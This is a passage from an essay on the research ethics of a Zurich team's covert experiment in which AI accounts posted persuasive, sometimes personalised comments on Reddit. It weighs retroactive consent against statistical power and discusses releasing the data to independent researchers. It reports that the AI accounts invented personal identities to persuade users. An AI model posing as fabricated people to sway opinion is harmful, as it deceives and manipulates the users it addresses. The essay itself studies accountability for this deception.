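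Leaving out the data of people who refuse consent afterwards would respect their wishes but weaken the results. If half of the 478 posters behind the published rates agreed, each condition would have about 80 posts, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more between personalised and generic comments, instead of 12. Angry users would also be more likely to refuse, and they may have responded differently to the AI. A researcher who expects to need consent afterwards therefore has a reason to design a study that people won't resent.

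A university could also give the data to independent researchers, who would check the figures and publish them without crediting the original team as authors. The team would lose the reward that might tempt others to run similar experiments, and the public would get a more reliable answer.

Jaidka and Ahmed's study of the released comments is the nearest thing to this so far. They analysed what the AI accounts wrote, not how users replied, and the moderators had released the comments with Reddit's permission. They also counted the identities the accounts had invented, which gave the forum's members a better idea of what had happened to them. People who would have rejected the Zurich team's paper can consistently accept this use of the comments, because it helps to hold that team to account and gives them no credit for a publication.
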